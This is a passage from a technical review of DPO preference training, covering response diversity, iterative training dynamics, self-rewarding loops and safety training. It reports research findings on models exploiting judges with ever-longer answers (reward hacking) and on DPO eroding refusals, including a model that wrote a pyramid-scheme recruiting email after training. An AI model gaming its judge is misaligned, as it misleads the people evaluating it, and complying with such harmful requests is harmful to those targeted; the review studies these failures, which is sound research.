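Liu and colleagues sampled candidates at temperature 0.7, Xiao and colleagues at 0.8 and Khaki and colleagues at 1, so their results don't show which temperature is best. Li and Khashabi varied the temperature and found that more varied responses from the same model didn't improve training because their quality fell. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset that varies both temperature and model. Each prompt has five candidates from four Qwen and Llama models, sampled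 at temperatures from 0.25 for the strongest model to 1.00 for one of two draws from a mid-sized one.

Raising the temperature after training is a poor substitute for training a model to give varied answers. If training has pushed a token's probability to 99.9%, a temperature of 1.5 lowers it only to 99.0%. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), temperature notably affected story variety only for an OLMo model that had received supervised fine-tuning. Changing top-p, a setting that cuts off unlikely tokens, had no discernible effect.

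*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO with a method that trains for variety, scoring each by the best of 30 answers. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to as much as 1.5 left the gap between the two methods at about 0.08 on one benchmark and narrowed it from 0.034 to 0.014 on another. The experiments used GRPO instead of DPO, so this is only indirect evidence about DPO.

### Rare good responses against common poor ones

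DPO can reduce variety even when the data contain several good answers. Under the ideal-policy formula, equally good responses keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy, so the one it favoured remains the most likely of them. A small $\beta$ also magnifies even slight differences in score.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed the selection rule to counter this. Their method, DivPO, leaves the DPO loss alone and builds each pair in three steps:

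1. Score all the candidates with a reward model.
2. Put the responses near the highest score in one group and those near the lowest in another. A setting $\rho$ determines how much of the range between the two scores each group covers.
3. Choose the rarest response in the high group and reject the most common one in the low group.

With $\rho=0.3$, the high group in the example contains the ten responses that scored 8 or more, and the low group contains the two that scored 0 and 3. DivPO might therefore choose an unusual response that scored 8 over the one that scored 11. It can measure rarity by the model's probability for a response, by how often the response's words appear in other candidates, or by asking a language model. At $\rho=0$, DivPO follows the ordinary rule of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

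Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Before further training, the model named more than 10% of its people Astrid. The researchers measured variety as the share of valid outputs with a distinct value, averaged over the three attributes. Variety was 20.4% with offline DPO and only 8.5% with online DPO, as the model trained on its own increasingly repetitive output. Online DivPO with word frequency reached 54.1%, and the reward model rated its outputs slightly higher than online DPO's. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points between online DivPO and online DPO.

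The trade-off between variety and quality was clearer when the model had to write five keywords for a story. DivPO with $\rho=0.3$ produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower.

For general instructions, the researchers drew 32 candidates for each of 10,000 prompts. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results and the number of distinct words across 32 responses to each instruction.

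| Training | Distinct words | Length-controlled win rate | Length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,393 | 23.6 | 2,643 |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3 | 1,915 |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.1$ | 1,181 | 42.7 | 1,978 |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.2$ | 1,178 | 44.1 | 1,835 |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.3$ | 1,327 | 41.7 | 1,985 |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.4$ | 1,455 | 42.3 | 2,138 |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.5$ | 1,910 | 31.3 | 3,878 |

Up to $\rho=0.4$, DivPO produced more variety than DPO with no measurable loss of quality. The small gains in win rate are mostly within the margin of error. At $\rho=0.5$, where any response in the upper half of the range can be the chosen one, the win rate fell by ten points and the answers doubled in length. Each added token lowers a text's probability, so a rule that favours improbable responses can also favour long ones. Longer answers also contain more distinct words, which may account for part of the 46%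 gain in variety at $\rho=0.4$.

The 46% gain is relative to DPO. Compared with the untrained model, variety fell by 5% at $\rho=0.3$ and rose by 4% at $\rho=0.4$, so on general instructions DivPO mostly prevented the loss of variety that DPO causes.

### Bringing back answers the model no longer gives

*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) found much the same on newer models, using the NoveltyBench benchmark to count how many of a model's answers to an open-ended prompt were really different.

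| Training | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before instruction training | 8.8 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| Instruction-trained model | 2.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| DPO | 2.6 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| DivPO | 2.6 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| ReDiPO | 6.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

On Llama 3.1, DivPO avoided most of DPO's loss of variety but didn't raise variety above the starting point on any of the three. Samuel and colleagues argue that selection can't recover answers that the instruction-trained model has almost stopped giving. Their method, ReDiPO, therefore draws 16 candidates from the base model and 16 from the instruction-trained one. The instruction-trained model rewrites the base model's responses in its own style, so that rough writing doesn't reveal which model they came from. After removing unsafe and poor responses, ReDiPO pairs candidates with similar reward scores and chooses the one that is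 less like its nearest neighbour in the pool.

In tests on OLMo-3, much depended on that last step. When the researchers formed pairs at random from the same filtered pool, the model gave 5.8 different answers, barely more than the 5.6 before training. Without the rewriting step, it gave 6.6. The researchers never removed the base model's responses altogether, so the tests don't measure how much the wider pool contributed.

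ReDiPO largely preserved quality, but Llama 3.1's accuracy on IFEval's precise instructions fell from 74.3% to 68.4%, and Qwen3's MT-Bench rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Ordinary DPO and DivPO lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy further, to 64.5% and 60.4%. Each result comes from a single training run on a model with at most 8 billion parameters. Samuel and colleagues also warn against using the method for factual questions, where unusual answers are often wrong.

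## What happens when each round trains on the last round's outputs?

Iterative DPO is a feedback loop, because each round of training changes the responses that the next round trains on. Developers often also replace the reference policy with the latest model, so the baseline changes from round to round. Sun and colleagues ran two rounds, which is too few to show the long-run behaviour. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse that behaviour mathematically in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* and find that the policy can settle, cycle or put almost all its probability on one response.

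### A solution that depends on the sampler

Their main analysis uses identity preference optimisation (IPO), the relative of DPO that Tang and colleagues used in their experiments. IPO doesn't assume that each response has a reward. It works with a table $P$, in which $P_{ij}$ is the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$. The policy should beat responses from the sampler $\mu$ as often as possible without moving too far from the reference:

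$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{i\sim\pi,\,j\sim\mu}\big[P_{ij}\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This $\beta$ is the inverse of DPO's, so a larger value weakens the pull towards the reference policy. DPO's common setting of 0.1 corresponds to 10 here. The solution is

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\times\mathrm{softmax}(\beta P\mu),\qquad (P\mu)_i=\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}$$

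where $(P\mu)_i$ is the average win rate of response $i$ against rivals from the sampler. The formula resembles the one for RLHF's ideal policy, with average win rates in place of rewards. But a win rate depends on the rivals, so the sampler affects the solution even with unlimited data.

### When the sampler decides which response ranks first

Suppose response A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C almost every time. The table shows each response's percentage win rate against each rival, then its average under each of two samplers.

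| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sampler: equal shares | Sampler: 90% A, 5% B, 5% C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 | 55 | 53.3 | 50.5 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 95 | 63.3 | 47.8 |
| C | 45 | 5 | 50 | 33.3 | 43.3 |

When the sampler produces A, B and C equally often, B has the highest average win rate because it beats C so often. If the reference policy gives all three responses the same probability and $\beta=10$, IPO makes B 2.7 times as likely as A. If the sampler mostly produces A, A becomes 1.3 times as likely as B.

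A response that beats every other one head to head, as A does, is a *Condorcet winner*. Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampler makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every table. But for any given table with such a winner, some sampler does. For example, it can draw the winner almost every time, so that every other response loses more than half its comparisons. A model that mostly writes good answers comes close to this, which is an argument for on-policy data. However, developers don't know the table in advance, and Chen and colleagues leave estimating it to future work.

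DPO has the same weakness. At its optimum, each response's implied average win rate against the sampler equals its true one. A higher implicit reward means a higher implied win rate, so DPO's implicit rewards rank responses in the same order as IPO's. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is the same for every sampler only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Gopalan and colleagues found a similar dependence on the sampler in policies with too few parameters to fit the true rewards. Here the dependence remains even for a policy with unlimited capacity, because no set of rewards reproduces the table.

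### Why good rivals sharpen the result

If preferences are *strongly transitive*, IPO ranks responses the same way for every sampler, apart from the effect of the reference policy. The sampler still changes how far apart the responses' probabilities are. Strong transitivity means that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy this condition.

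A prompt might have two good responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a terrible one with a reward of −4. Both good responses beat the terrible one at least 98% of the time, so those comparisons barely distinguish the good responses from each other. IPO with $\beta=10$ makes the best response 1.7 times as likely as the second best if the sampler produces the terrible response 80% of the time, and 6.5 times as likely if it does so 20% of the time.

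Chen and colleagues prove that moving the sampler towards higher-ranked responses widens such gaps under certain conditions. These conditions hold, for example, when a few good responses compete closely with each other and beat a long tail of bad ones. A model that has just improved produces more of the good responses, so its next round of training may separate them further.

The proven result for DPO is weaker. Shifting the sampler slightly towards equal shares or towards the worst response reduces a weighted average of the gaps. The proof neglects a term that is small only when the gaps are already large, and it doesn't cover individual pairs.

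### Rock, paper, scissors

To model repeated training, Chen and colleagues mix old and new policies in two places:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)}\propto\pi_t^{\,\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\alpha},\qquad \mu_t=\lambda\,\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_0$$

The setting $\alpha$ determines how closely the reference follows the current policy $\pi_t$. At $\alpha = 0$ the reference never changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is always the latest model. The setting $\lambda$ is the share of responses that are on-policy, and the rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$. Each round moves the policy all the way to the IPO solution.

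The loop can fail to settle when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$. Cycles like this can arise when judges weigh several qualities or disagree with each other. An even split between the three responses is a resting point, but it is unstable if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3}>1$$

Near the even split, each round rotates the policy's deviation from that split and multiplies its size by the square root of the left side. With $a=0.3$ and fully on-policy sampling, oscillation begins at $\beta \approx 5.8$ when $\alpha=0$ and at $\beta \approx 2.5$ when $\alpha=0.9$. If the reference always follows the latest model, any amount of on-policy sampling causes oscillation.

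The next table follows the probabilities of A, B and C, in per cent, with $a=0.3$, $\alpha=0$ and $\lambda=1$.

| Round | $\beta=4$ | $\beta=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40, 30, 30 | 40, 30, 30 |
| 1 | 33, 29, 37 | 33, 26, 42 |
| 2 | 30, 35, 35 | 22, 40, 38 |
| 3 | 33, 35, 31 | 33, 46, 21 |
| 4 | 35, 33, 33 | 56, 22, 22 |

At first A is the most common response, so C, which beats A, does well. Once C is common, B does well, and then A again. The swings die out with $\beta=4$, but with $\beta=8$ A returns after four rounds with a larger share than it started with.

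A second theorem guarantees that the policy converges, from any starting point and for any table of preferences, if

$$\alpha+\frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\big\lVert P-\tfrac12\big\rVert_2<1$$

where the norm is the largest singular value of the table after subtracting ½ from every entry. In the example it is about 0.52, so with $\alpha=0$ and $\lambda=1$ convergence is certain for $\beta$ below about 3.8. The condition is cautious, since the even split stays locally stable up to 5.8. Developers can satisfy it by strengthening the pull towards the reference, keeping the reference closer to the original model or mixing in more off-policy data.

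DPO oscillates more easily because it converts win rates into log-odds, which change four times as fast near 50%. This replaces $a^2$ in the instability condition with $16a^2$. With DPO's usual $\beta$ of 0.1, a fixed reference and fully on-policy data, a cycle in which each response wins just over 54% of the time would be enough to cause oscillation. Real training should be steadier than this, because each round stops long before reaching the optimum.

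The convergence guarantee for DPO is too strict to be useful in practice. With four responses, a fixed source that samples them equally, and half the data on-policy, the guarantee applies only if DPO's $\beta$ is above 128.

### Collapse onto one response

When preferences have no cycles, the policy can become too concentrated. Chen and colleagues prove that if every round uses the latest model as its reference, and preferences are strongly transitive with no exact ties between neighbouring responses, the top response's probability approaches 100%. The policy's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, approaches zero.

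If $\alpha$ is below 1, the policy never reaches that extreme but can come close. After enough rounds, the top response has a probability of at least

$$1-\left(\exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta\lambda\delta}{2(1-\alpha)}\Big)-1\right)^{-1}$$

where $\delta$ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest gap in average win rate between neighbouring responses, measured against the fixed source.

The role of $\alpha$ is easier to see from the update itself. If the policy has stopped changing, any two responses must satisfy

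$$\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},j}}+\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\Big((P\mu)_i-(P\mu)_j\Big)$$

An $\alpha$ of 0.9 therefore has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, which are equally likely under the original reference, and A beats B 60% of the time. With $\beta=10$, IPO gives A a probability of 73% if the reference is fixed and more than 99.99% if $\alpha=0.9$.

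On-policy sampling matters less than one might infer from the theorem. The theorem's bound contains $\lambda$, but it also contains a factor of $1-\lambda$ through $\delta$, so it guarantees nothing when the data is fully on-policy. In the formula for the resting point, $\lambda$ only changes which other responses each response is compared with. Accordingly, the appendix's collapse theorem for DPO depends on $\beta/(1-\alpha)$ with no separate factor of $\lambda$, although it still requires some off-policy data when $\alpha$ is below 1.

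### A simulation with human scores

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on tables built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored responses on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of responses, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a win probability. They kept only the 118 tables that were cyclic and the 4,924 that were strongly transitive.

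They then applied the update equations for 3,000 rounds. On the cyclic tables, larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta\lambda$ strengthened IPO's oscillations on average. On the strongly transitive tables, larger values brought IPO's entropy close to zero. DPO behaved similarly, except that $\alpha$ had little effect on the size of its oscillations. When the researchers varied $\lambda$ separately, more on-policy sampling slightly raised the final entropy for both methods, which contradicts their claim that on-policy sampling promotes collapse.

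The experiment simulates the equations rather than training a language model. The cycles also come partly from its design, because the same person could prefer A to B for correctness and B to C for brevity without having cyclic preferences overall. Even with this design, fewer than 2% of the tables were cyclic, so concentration is probably the more common risk.

### Models that judge themselves

Multi-round training became popular with self-rewarding models in 2024. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the original method, by Yuan and colleagues. A single model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them using a judging prompt, and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. Each round therefore changes the judge as well as the sampler.

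In early work, self-rewarding models and a related method, SPPO, improved for at most three rounds, according to *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024). In the paper's own test with a language model as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had length-controlled win rates of 20.3%, 21.8% and 16.9% after successive rounds. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts may have contributed to the drop.

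In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds, with new prompts in each. GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard results. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate for a variant that can also use the starting model's responses as rejected responses.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Length, characters | AlpacaEval 2, with old rejected responses |
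|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.7 | 6.3 | 1,324 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 1,567 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 17.0 | 7.7 | 1,789 | 21.0 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 9.4 | 1,865 | 24.8 |
| 4 | 19.9 | 8.8 | 1,882 | 25.7 |

Ordinary self-rewarding gained about eight points in the first two rounds and three in the next two. Over the same period, the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses, as scored by GPT-4o mini, shrank by a factor of nine. Wang and colleagues argue that this slows learning. As the model improves, its chosen and rejected responses become more alike, and the difference between their gradients shrinks. The researchers prove that this gradient difference is at most proportional to the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. The five-point scale may also cause some of the narrowing, because it leaves little room to separate good answers.

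Their remedy draws seven responses from the current model and seven from the starting model. The best current response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of all 14 becomes the rejected one. Only the rejected response can be old, and only when it scores lower than every new one, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Tang and colleagues' finding that stale pairs work poorly. The larger pool may explain part of the gain, because the lowest of 14 scores tends to be lower than the lowest of seven. The paper doesn't test drawing all 14 responses from the current model.

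The full method also trains a temporary model each round and uses its best response as the chosen one if it scores higher than the current choice. Two rounds of this raised the length-controlled win rate to 27.9%. The gain over ordinary self-rewarding depended on the model. The best raw win rate rose from 19.7% to 29.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 32.9% to 33.7% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

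Two other loops in the same study performed poorly. One only fine-tuned the model on its own highest-rated responses, and the length-controlled win rate ended at 6.6%, below the starting point. The other, SPIN, always uses the dataset's answer as the chosen response and the current model's as the rejected one. Its win rate never exceeded 8.9%. SPIN may have done poorly because, according to Pan and colleagues' analysis, DPO with fixed chosen responses and rejected ones from the current policy behaves much like supervised fine-tuning.

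Training a model on its own judgments can also make its most likely responses even more likely. In one setup that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model. If training fits those rewards exactly, with that model as the reference and $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Three responses at 50%, 30% and 20% become 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and the first reaches 98% after three. This helps if the most likely response is right, but nothing in the loop corrects it if it is wrong.

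### Longer answers and exploited judges

Many judges favour long answers, so a model trained over several rounds can learn to write longer and longer ones. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports an extreme case. After three rounds of iterative DPO without a length penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote answers nearly three times as long as GPT-4's, some with meaningless repetition. Its raw win rate had risen quickly, but its length-controlled win rate was only 12%. Adding a length penalty to the loss prevented most of the growth in length.

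Answers have kept growing longer in newer work. When this happened in their online chat runs, Lanchantin and colleagues divided rewards by length when choosing which saved version of the model to keep, but they didn't correct the training signal. In Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding runs, length rose by 42% over four rounds, but the length-controlled score rose too, so the model had learned more than to write longer answers.

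A better judge is a more direct solution. Both of Wang and colleagues' methods clearly improved when a separate judge model, AutoJ-13B, replaced the model's own judgements, while the smaller AutoJ-6B did about as well as self-judging. Developers can also train the judge between rounds. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model grades its own judgements and trains on those grades too. Its developers argue that reward hacking becomes more likely if the judge stops improving.

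*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested updating the learned reward model between rounds, in simulations where a stronger reward model served as the ground truth. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round as the learned reward models became more accurate, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. These experiments used RLHF with a separate reward model, so the results might differ for DPO.

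### Less variety, and a moving reference

The collapse theorem predicts that variety will fall over repeated rounds, and language models show the same tendency. *DIVE* describes this loss of variety as accumulating from round to round. To counter it, the method samples more responses per question and keeps responses from all earlier rounds in the pool, instead of using only the latest model's.

Lanchantin and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. On maths, it fell sharply in every online and semi-online run, even when answer length stayed stable. Adding an entropy bonus to the loss didn't reliably prevent this. On chat, entropy fell less.

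The difference between their maths and chat runs with DPO fits the theory, because they refreshed the reference policy only in the maths runs. But the tasks and rewards also differed, so this isn't a clean test. GRPO also lost entropy on maths, so refreshing DPO's reference can't be the only cause of the loss.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* advises against using the previous policy as the reference. If each round reaches its optimum, the changes multiply, and after $K$ rounds the policy is

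$$\pi_K\;\propto\;\pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,r}{\beta}\right)$$

with $\beta$ in DPO's usual sense. Ten rounds at $\beta=0.1$ therefore aim for the same policy as one round at 0.01. This maximises reward in the end, but the model no longer reproduces the preferences in the data. If a response wins 60% of comparisons, the policy should imply a 60% chance that it wins, and the repeated updates push that figure towards 100%.

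Developers may still want a moving reference for stability. Lanchantin and colleagues found that it made their maths runs less likely to collapse into very short answers. They suspect the collapse happened because the model's answers were either very short or very long, with few in between.

As a compromise, methods that train on reward scores can subtract the implicit reward the policy has already learned from those scores before each new round. The reference can then change between rounds without the same preference being counted twice. If the full amount is subtracted, an ideal learner ends up with the same policy it would have reached with a fixed reference. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* treats how much to subtract as a setting to tune.

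### Why this doesn't contradict the convergence proof

That paper also contains the proof that on-policy DPO converges quickly as its coverage improves. The proof depends on different assumptions from the warnings about oscillation and collapse.

| | Convergence proof | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Bradley–Terry | Any table | Whatever the model's scores imply |
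| Reference policy | Fixed | Fixed, moving or in between | The previous round's model |
| Labels | From the true preferences | From the true preferences | From the model itself |
| Data per round | Finite, in large batches | Unlimited | A few thousand prompts |

The results agree where their assumptions overlap. With Bradley–Terry preferences and a fixed reference, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the sampler, so Chen and colleagues' loop reaches it in the first round and stays there. The convergence proof also shows how many labelled pairs are needed to reach it with finite data. The policy may still be highly concentrated, but only because $\beta$, in DPO's sense, is small, and repeating the rounds doesn't concentrate it further.

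The proof also doesn't rule out ever-longer answers. It assumes that the labels reflect the true preferences, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* notes that the policy otherwise converges to the labeller's preferences. If the labeller favours longer answers, a policy that converges as the proof predicts will produce long answers.

Its experiments are consistent with the warning about moving references. REBEL, the method that got worse after its third round, uses the previous policy as the reference in its standard form. But REBEL also uses a different loss from DPO, so the moving reference may not have caused the decline.

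Oscillation remains untested in language models. The multi-round experiments here stop after three to five rounds. With a fixed reference, a preference cycle near the even split takes four rounds to return to its starting point. With $\alpha=0.9$, at the point where oscillation begins, it takes about 14. Detecting oscillation would require longer runs that track which kinds of answer become more or less common, and average win rates could miss it.

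## Does the source of the responses affect safety training?

Most of the experiments so far measured general helpfulness, maths or knowledge. Developers also use DPO to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and the source of the responses can matter more for this. A model can even become less likely to refuse after training on pairs of its own responses.

### Seven datasets for the same prompts

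In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs in seven ways from the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts. Before DPO, they fine-tuned six base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on a mix of UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF. After DPO, each model answered 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The *attack success rate* is the share of answers rated 5, so lower is better.

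| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, highest reward | Model's own, lowest reward | 14% | 1–29% |
| Highest reward from 11 models | Lowest reward from 11 models | 22% | 4–39% |
| SafeRLHF, human label | SafeRLHF, human label | 26% | 4–41% |
| Highest reward from the six small models | Lowest reward from the six small models | 28% | 3–45% |
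| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| SafeRLHF, human label | Model's own | 57% | 31–69% |

Training on a model's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models, but for three of them the lead over the pool of 11 models was three points or less, which is too small to trust with 100 test prompts. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

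A second measure counts an attack as successful whenever the answer lacks a standard refusal phrase. By that measure, the 11-model pool matched or beat the model's own responses every time. The measure is unreliable, though, because a model can refuse without using one of those phrases. For one Mistral model, it gave an attack success rate of 90%, while GPT-4o's ratings gave 4%.

The large gap between the top and bottom of the table could come from the source of the responses or from how they were labelled. In the last three rows, the model's own response was always the rejected one, and nobody checked whether it was worse. These models had just been fine-tuned on safety data, so some of the rejected responses were probably good refusals. The three datasets labelled by a reward model allow a fairer comparison. Among them, the model's own responses led by 8 to 14 points rather than 40.

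The third and last rows use the same chosen responses, so the difference between them must come from the rejected responses rather than from poor chosen ones. Replacing SafeRLHF's rejected responses with the model's own raised the average attack success rate from 26% to 57%, either because some of the model's responses were safe or because they were easy to recognise as its own.

### Learning to recognise the author

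Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model wrote every rejected one, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. It fell slowly when the model wrote both. They also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for the model's own pairs overlapped. They infer that DPO had taught the model to favour GPT-4o's style instead of safe behaviour.

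Such a shortcut could also block further learning. Once style alone has separated a pair by 5 units of implicit reward, the pair's gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007, so further training on it will teach the model very little about how the two responses differ in safety.

Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. Very easy pairs may teach style, and there may be no clear difference in safety between the responses in very hard ones. Easy separation isn't always a bad sign, though, because a refusal and instructions for building a weapon also look different on the surface, and training should teach that difference.

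The researchers tried to find the responsible features in the pairs that combined SafeRLHF's chosen responses with the model's own. The attack success rate was originally 51%, compared with 49% after they matched the average lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so none of these changes clearly helped. The shortcut explanation fits what Curci and colleagues found in pairs from two fixed models, but it is unproven in both cases.

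### When a model's own refusals make it comply

Using a model's own responses avoids differences between authors, but those differences aren't the only danger. Razin and colleagues tested training on a model's own responses with two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model ranked refusals above non-refusals, and the reward model PairRM ranked pairs in which both responses were of the same type.

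DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the data rewarded compliance. In one example, before training, Llama declined twice, in nearly the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

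The cause was likelihood displacement. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was training the model to make one refusal more likely and a very similar one less likely. The model's internal representations of the two largely overlapped, so the overall probability of refusing fell. Training separately on pairs of two non-refusals had the same effect.

The training process caused the fall in refusals. In these data, a non-refusal is never preferred to a refusal, so a policy that fitted all the preferences exactly would be safer and refuse more often than the model did before training. DPO moved away from that solution because the same parameters determine the probability of every response.

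### Filtering out pairs that are too similar

To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues used a version of their CHES similarity score that corrects for length. Let $m_w$ and $m_l$ be the averages of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The corrected score is

$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}=\langle m_w,m_l\rangle-\lVert m_w\rVert^2$$

and a higher value means more similar responses. For example, suppose the embeddings have only two dimensions. A refusal averages $(3,1)$, a second refusal averages $(2.9,1.1)$, and a harmful answer averages $(1,3)$. The score is −0.2 for the two refusals and −4 for the refusal and the harmful answer, so the filter would discard the first pair and keep the second.

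The original score sums the embeddings instead of averaging them, which would be a serious problem here because refusals tend to be short. If each refusal has 20 tokens and the harmful answer has 200, the score is −80 for the pair of refusals and 20,000 for the pair containing a refusal and the harmful answer. A filter based on this score would discard the second pair, which is the more useful one.

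Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores prevented the drop in refusals. The researchers also tried adding a supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses and, separately, replacing the models' own responses with SORRY-Bench's "gold" responses, which came from many different models and had human labels. The table includes the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses.

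| Training | Gemma 2B, log-probability | Llama 3 8B, log-probability | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% least similar own pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |

Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the supervised loss did, even though the chosen responses still became less likely. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make this displacement benign.

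However, the filter has to discard most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% of them also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept, probably because few pairs contained both a refusal and a non-refusal. If Llama refused 74.4% of the time and gave two refusals for at least 70% of prompts, at most about 9% of prompts could have produced one of each.

Filtering may also be a poor idea outside safety training. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, but they did not test the filter there. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that pairs should not be discarded for being difficult or causing displacement. In its UltraFeedback experiments, the other remedy, adding a supervised loss to DPO, roughly halved a Llama 3 8B model's alignment scores.

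### One author, two kinds of answer

The two main experiments got opposite results when training on models' own responses, probably because the paired responses differed more in safety in one experiment than in the other. Wang and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses to each prompt, from models that still often complied with harmful requests. Razin and colleagues sampled only two responses to each prompt, from models that usually refused, so the responses in most pairs were equally safe.

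Their results with outside responses are easier to reconcile. The gold pairs came from many models and worked well, and in *More is Less* the pool of 11 models did far better than pairing GPT-4o's responses with those of the model being trained. Mixing responses from several models seems to do most harm when the source of a response reveals whether it was chosen or rejected. On general benchmarks, He and colleagues found the same, with mixed pairs working well only if either source could supply the chosen response.

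A developer can avoid both problems by having one model write a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt. *Index SLM Technical Report* describes using this method for the 1.9-billion-parameter Index chat model. The developers used a system prompt to make the SFT model refuse, and paired that refusal with the model's ordinary response. They had also tried refusals written by people, to which the model assigned very low probability. Training on those made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities, while training on its own refusals had neither effect. The report gives no figures for this comparison.

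Drawing more responses can supply the contrast without special instructions. If a model refuses a particular request 75% of the time, two samples will include both a refusal and a non-refusal 38% of the time, and eight samples will 90% of the time. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) describes a method that draws eight responses per prompt and discards prompts whose responses are all safe or all unsafe. It then pairs the highest-reward safe response with the lowest-reward unsafe one. To get both safe and unsafe responses on difficult prompts, it first combines each harmful request with an unrelated harmless one.

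*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a simpler check. The SFT model writes four responses to each safety prompt, and a judge model scores them from 1 to 5. The developers keep a pair only if the best response scores above 3 and the worst scores at least one point lower. This rule excludes pairs of equally good refusals but still allows pairs of refusals that differ slightly in quality.

These methods need a model that sometimes refuses. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters that complied with almost every harmful request. They tried DPO three times over two generations of the model, once with self-generated pairs and twice with pairs from outside sources, and it failed each time. With the self-generated pairs, the model learned to rank nearly all of them correctly but refused none of 16 held-out requests.

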